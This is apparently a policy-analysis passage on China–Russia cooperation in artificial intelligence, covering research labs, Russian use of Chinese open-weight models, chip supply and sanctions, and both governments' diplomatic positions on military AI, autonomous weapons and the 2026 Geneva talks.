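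The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC and Russia Operationalize Strategic Partnership* took a more positive view of the 2025 summit, finding practical mechanisms for closer alignment in AI and other sectors under American scrutiny. The 2026 summit offers little support for this view on AI. According to Bogusz and Rodkiewicz's *No change in course* (2026), sixteen of the 42 agreements signed around that summit were between educational institutions or media organisations, and almost all the rest were memoranda or protocols of intent. The only concrete economic agreement they found was for a railway line.

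### Research and models

Universities have done more than the ministries, although on a small scale. Shenzhen MSU-BIT University, which is run by Moscow State University and the Beijing Institute of Technology, scheduled a ceremony on 27 January 2026 to launch a China–Russia laboratory for AI algorithms. The university's programme includes well-known mathematicians from both countries. The laboratory has staff and premises, which makes it more concrete than a memorandum, but a launch ceremony doesn't show that it has produced any research. Another laboratory is only an idea so far, according to Novosibirsk State University's *Shenzhen University Proposes Joint AI Laboratory with NSU*.

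Russian and Chinese institutions have completed some joint work. HSE University's *Human-centered barriers to the introduction of AI in the public sector* (2026) presents a comparison of Russia and China by the Moscow university and Huazhong University of Science and Technology. HSE University's *AI, Robotization and Energy* announces a report on Chinese industry, written with an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Both studies examine how organisations adopt AI, and neither improves either country's models or chips.

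China's most useful contribution to Russian developers has probably been its open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters for others to run and adapt. T-Bank, a large Russian online bank under American sanctions, built its T-Pro models on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Yandex said in February 2025 that it had used Qwen's parameters as the starting point for training YandexGPT 5 Pro. Both companies could have done this without any agreement between Xi and Putin, because Alibaba offers the models worldwide.

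Russian officials and executives don't want to rely on continued access to Chinese models. In July 2026 Alexander Vedyakhin of Sberbank, who also chairs the AI Alliance's supervisory board, was asked in Shanghai about restrictions on that access. He said the restrictions confirmed the Alliance's strategy, because its members had built their own language models from scratch, according to the AI Alliance's *Russia Identifies Three Key Areas of Cooperation with China on AI* (2026). That is not true of every model from Yandex, a founder of the Alliance. Concern about access is still reasonable, because a company can keep using parameters it has already downloaded but has no right to the next version.

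Vedyakhin also named three areas, not including chips, in which he said talks with China had progressed to concrete projects: joint degrees for AI engineers, common approaches to accountability and security standards, and technology for cybersecurity and smart cities.

### Chips

After the May 2026 summit, Russia said it hoped to run its flagship AI model on Chinese chips. Lozinskaya (2026), a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, warns that this could make Russia dependent on China for the most important technology of the day. So far, no contract or delivery has been made public.

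China would have trouble supplying Russia with many chips even if it wanted to. In June 2025 the American official in charge of export controls estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year, mostly for customers in China. Output has grown since, but Chinese AI companies now need far more computing power too. Part of the shortage comes from the American controls on chipmaking machines. Russia therefore has a practical reason to object to restrictions on China, in addition to its complaint about the sanctions it faces.

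Payment is also difficult. A Chinese bank that handled a large chip purchase by Sberbank would risk secondary sanctions, and Russian importers complained throughout 2024 that Chinese banks were delaying or refusing their payments. Despite this risk, total trade between the two countries rose 28 per cent year on year to more than $185 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to China Daily. But a bank may be more willing to take the risk for oil, which China buys in huge quantities, than for a few thousand processors.

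Distrust on both sides limits cooperation. fromcyberia notes that Russian security officials know the threat of Chinese espionage and are unlikely to welcome Chinese software in industry, and that China probably feels the same about Russian code. In July 2026 Putin signed a law introducing the legal categories of "sovereign" and "national" AI models, Grudtsinov reported. Running a sovereign model on Chinese processors would be an awkward compromise, but Russia makes no comparable chips.

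Russia has not committed itself to Chinese partners alone. On 27 November 2026, eight days after Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, his envoy Kirill Dmitriev said that the United States, China and other countries were interested in joint AI projects with Russia, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. Any sizeable project with American companies would first need relief from the sanctions that Putin and Xi have jointly condemned every year since 2024.

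## Military uses of AI

In the UN translation of the 2024 statement, the two governments encourage "proper handling of the military application of AI". The statement contains nothing else on the subject. The governments did not define proper handling, and almost any policy would satisfy the phrase. They did not rule out any weapon, require a human to approve an attack, or mention the laws of war or the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, in which both take part.

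China and Russia ask for more on space weapons than on military AI. In the same part of the text that Fu and Nebenzia sent to the UN, they call for early negotiations on a legally binding treaty against placing weapons in outer space, based on a draft they wrote. They had no such draft for AI and, as their UN votes show, no common view of what one should contain. Even China's Global AI Governance Initiative is a little firmer on military AI than the joint statement, since it calls on all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible in developing and using it.

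### The American declaration

The US-led alternative in May 2024 was the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The State Department presented a first version in The Hague in February 2023 and a revised one that November, when other governments began to endorse it. It is not binding. Governments that endorse it accept ten measures, including these:

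- reviewing the legality of military AI, above all under the laws of war
- having senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences
- giving each system a well-defined purpose and testing it throughout its life
- training operators so that they don't trust its output blindly
- keeping the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways

By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, most of them American allies and partners. China and Russia had not, and neither had India.

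The declaration gives military planners practical guidance, which the Chinese–Russian phrase does not. But it does not ban autonomous weapons or provide for inspections, and it lets each government decide how much testing is enough. China could probably have endorsed it without changing much in its armed forces. China's reluctance is easier to explain by who wrote the declaration and where, because China wanted the UN to lead and Russia wanted to keep the subject in Geneva.

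Nothing in "proper handling" contradicts the American measures, and a government could support both texts.

### Who decides on nuclear use

The United States, Britain and France had already committed to leaving decisions on nuclear weapons to humans. On 2 May 2024, two weeks before Xi and Putin met, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia.

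The joint statement does not include the commitment to human control over nuclear use that the United States had requested. In its nuclear passages, Xi and Putin reaffirm the January 2022 declaration by the five recognised nuclear powers that nobody can win a nuclear war, but they don't mention AI. This is weak evidence that they refused the request, because officials had probably settled most of the text before the request, and a bilateral anniversary document was an unlikely place to answer it. The American declaration on military AI also omits the commitment. Its February 2023 version included human control over nuclear use, but the State Department left that out of the version it opened for endorsement.

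Six months after the joint statement, China accepted that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed this at their meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting. It was an oral understanding with no means of verification, and it did not specify what AI may do earlier in the process, such as interpreting warning data.

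The next Chinese–Russian text is therefore more informative than the 2024 one. On 8 May 2025 Xi and Putin issued a separate joint statement on global strategic stability. Tan and Tarabrin (2025), the two countries' ambassadors to the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague, circulated it in Russian, Chinese and English. Nearly all of it concerns nuclear risk, including missile flight times, disarming strikes and the Golden Dome, but one sentence covers military AI. The statement does not mention human control over the use of nuclear weapons, although China had affirmed that principle with the United States six months earlier. Russia may have refused to include it, or China may never have raised it.

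Russian doctrine, as revised in November 2024, reserves the decision on nuclear use to the president. That is close to the Western pledge in effect, but it doesn't address automation. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing on a launch order if an attack has killed the leadership, and has never explained publicly how much of it is automatic. In late 2025 Russia voted against a General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. So did the United States, despite its own pledge.

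### Positions on autonomous weapons

China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It defines these weapons very narrowly. A weapon must be lethal, operate without any human control from start to finish, be impossible to stop once launched, kill indiscriminately, and be able to learn and expand its functions beyond what people expect. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. A drone that picks its own targets but can be stopped after launch would fall outside the ban.

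China has since taken a similar position. In June 2026, its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting on military AI that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Shen also wanted governance by consensus and an "appropriate" role for the UN. That wording is more cautious than China and Russia's call a year earlier for a central UN role on AI in general.

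Russia opposes any new law on lethal autonomous weapons, arguing that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It wants discussion confined to the Group of Governmental Experts, which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group works by consensus, so Russia can block any result there, which it can't do in the General Assembly.

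The American position on a treaty is closer to Russia's than to China's. A Pentagon directive, which the Biden administration updated in January 2023, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The Biden administration also opposed a binding treaty. It supported most of the non-binding international work, but the Trump administration has largely stopped supporting it.

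| Text or vote | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague summit call to action, February 2023 | endorsed | endorsed | not invited |
| General Assembly on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | for | abstained | against |
| Seoul summit blueprint, September 2024 | endorsed | did not endorse | did not endorse |
| General Assembly on autonomous weapons, December 2024 | for | abstained | against |
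| General Assembly on military AI, December 2024 | for | for | against |
| General Assembly on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | against | abstained | against |
| General Assembly on military AI, December 2025 | against | for | against |
| A Coruña summit text, February 2026 | did not sign | did not sign | did not sign |

The General Assembly adopted the three resolutions on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, 166 to 3 and 164 to 6. They created no rules. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and in 2024 it arranged consultations in New York. The separate resolutions on military AI, led by the Netherlands and South Korea, also cover uses other than weapons, such as intelligence and planning. They resulted in the Geneva meeting where Shen spoke.

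The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI, and those in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña each produced a non-binding text. China endorsed The Hague's short call to action in 2023 but not Seoul's more detailed blueprint in 2024. At A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed, and the United States was no longer among them.

Seven months after promising to "coordinate positions" on AI regulation in international bodies, China and Russia voted differently on both resolutions in December 2024. They split again in December 2025, this time with the United States voting the same way as Russia. The votes show that China and Russia had no common policy on military AI for the 2024 statement to express. They don't prove that the two countries broke their promise, since coordination can mean consulting each other without agreeing.

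### The wording in 2025 and 2026

In their May 2025 statement on strategic stability, the two governments replaced "proper handling" with a loose promise to cooperate. The English version says they "note the need for further cooperation on the issues of military application" of AI, bilaterally and in multilateral bodies. Interfax's *Russia, China to deepen cooperation to strengthen global strategic stability* (2025) quoted the same English text from the Kremlin's website.

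The Russian and Chinese texts that Tan and Tarabrin circulated both support the translation "issues". The Russian has *po voprosam* ("on questions of") and the Chinese has 问题 (*wenti*, "question" or "issue"). On the most natural reading, military AI is a subject for the two governments to discuss. The sentence also appears among matters for arms control diplomats, between a complaint about the AUKUS pact of Australia, Britain and the United States and a paragraph on the biological weapons treaty.

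The Russian and Chinese versions differ on where the cooperation should take place. In Russian, as in English, it is to happen "primarily" in the Group of Governmental Experts. In Chinese, the group is an example, in a phrase that translates roughly as "bilateral and multilateral frameworks such as" the group. This difference matches the two countries' conduct. Russia has tried to keep discussion of military AI within the group, which meets in Geneva, while China has also supported work through the UN General Assembly.

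Xi and Putin repeated the intention in their general joint statement of May 2026. TASS translated it as an "intention to develop cooperation on the military application" of AI, and Friends of Socialist China has a similar translation, which names the Geneva group. Neither translation includes the word "issues". Several commentators took the sentence to announce broader cooperation. Digital Watch's *Russia–China Summit signals deepening cooperation across AI, industry, and digital economy* (2026) described an intention to collaborate on the "development and application" of military AI. Lozinskaya called the inclusion of military applications alarming but did not predict joint weapons.

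Neither translation supports the word "development", because developing cooperation on a subject is different from developing a technology together. The missing "issues" is also weak evidence for a stronger reading, because translators easily drop the word. For example, the Russian text uses *po voprosam* again at the end of the 2025 statement, in a promise of practical cooperation on strategic stability, and the official English omits it.

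That closing sentence also supports the opposite reading. It uses *po voprosam* after the words "practical cooperation", so the phrase does not by itself limit the parties to talking. The bilateral half of the promise has no obvious limit either. The wording permits joint military work on AI but does not announce any.

The context in 2026 favours the diplomatic reading. In Friends of Socialist China's translation, the parties "reaffirmed" cooperation, which points back to 2025, and they say elsewhere that the positions in the strategic stability statement remain relevant. Their promises about the armed forces appear in a separate passage on exercises, patrols and trust between the two militaries, which does not mention AI. There is also a diplomatic precedent in the February 2024 consultations in Beijing, where officials compared the two countries' doctrines and initiatives on military AI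 and agreed to keep cooperating, mainly in the Geneva group. The 2025 sentence closely follows the Russian Foreign Ministry's account of that meeting.

### Evidence of joint military work

A week after the 2026 summit, a journalist asked the Chinese defence ministry how it would carry out the military part of the joint statement. The ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, mentioned joint exercises, sea and air patrols, and better coordination, according to Xinhua's *Militaries of China and Russia Will Continue to Broaden and Deepen Cooperation* (2026). He did not mention AI. The ministry would be unlikely to disclose a secret weapons programme at a press conference, so his answer is little evidence of whether one exists, but it suggests that the Chinese military did not regard AI as one of the summit's public results.

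The better evidence of practical help comes from the war in Ukraine, and most of it involves trade. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that uses AI to find targets. Its computer was a Chinese-made board with an American Nvidia processor. A Russian manufacturer could have bought such a board without the Chinese government's involvement, and probably without its knowledge.

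In September 2024 Reuters reported, citing documents it had seen, that a Russian state arms company had developed and tested a long-range attack drone in China with the help of Chinese specialists. The following month the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies over a related Russian drone, the Garpiya. China denied supplying weapons and said it controlled drone exports strictly. If the reports are accurate, some Chinese companies have gone well beyond selling parts. But the reports concern airframes, engines and production, and don't show the two countries training military models together or sharing software for choosing targets.

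No joint military AI programme has become public. An exchange would make sense, because Russia has combat data that China lacks and China has the stronger AI industry. But both armed forces would have reason to hesitate, because sharing military AI software would reveal how they find and select targets. Outsiders would probably see signs of an exchange in captured equipment or sanctions notices before it appeared in a joint statement.

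### The Geneva talks in November 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2017. In 2023 the convention's members gave it until the end of 2026 to formulate elements of an "instrument", but left open whether that would be a treaty or something weaker. The group worked on a two-tier draft under which states would prohibit weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law and regulate the rest. The convention's review conference in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026 was to decide what to do with this work.

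On 22 October, 50 states asked for a strict negotiating mandate. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, says the Ireland-led group's plan was for experts to meet for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting. France and Germany, both major American allies, were among the 50, although the United States opposed the request. In *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, Edwards (2026) quotes the head of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots as saying that about a dozen countries opposed a binding instrument, including the United States, Israel and Russia. The campaign counted 130 countries in favour.

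Russia held up the conference on its opening day with a dispute over the rights of observers, Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. The final session ran overnight and ended shortly before five on Saturday morning without overcoming Russia's objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

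The members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but not that it should be binding, and they kept the consensus rule. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement while admitting that the glass might look half empty, and that Stop Killer Robots called it a watered-down mandate. Moving from "elements" to an instrument is some progress, but any of the convention's 128 parties can still block the text in 2028, and Russia has just shown that it is willing to do so.

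Activists blamed both Russia and the United States for the outcome, but *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the block on formal negotiations to Russia. China has told the Geneva group that it could accept a binding instrument when conditions are ripe. As long as Russia and the United States resist one, China can hold that position without accepting limits on its own weapons.
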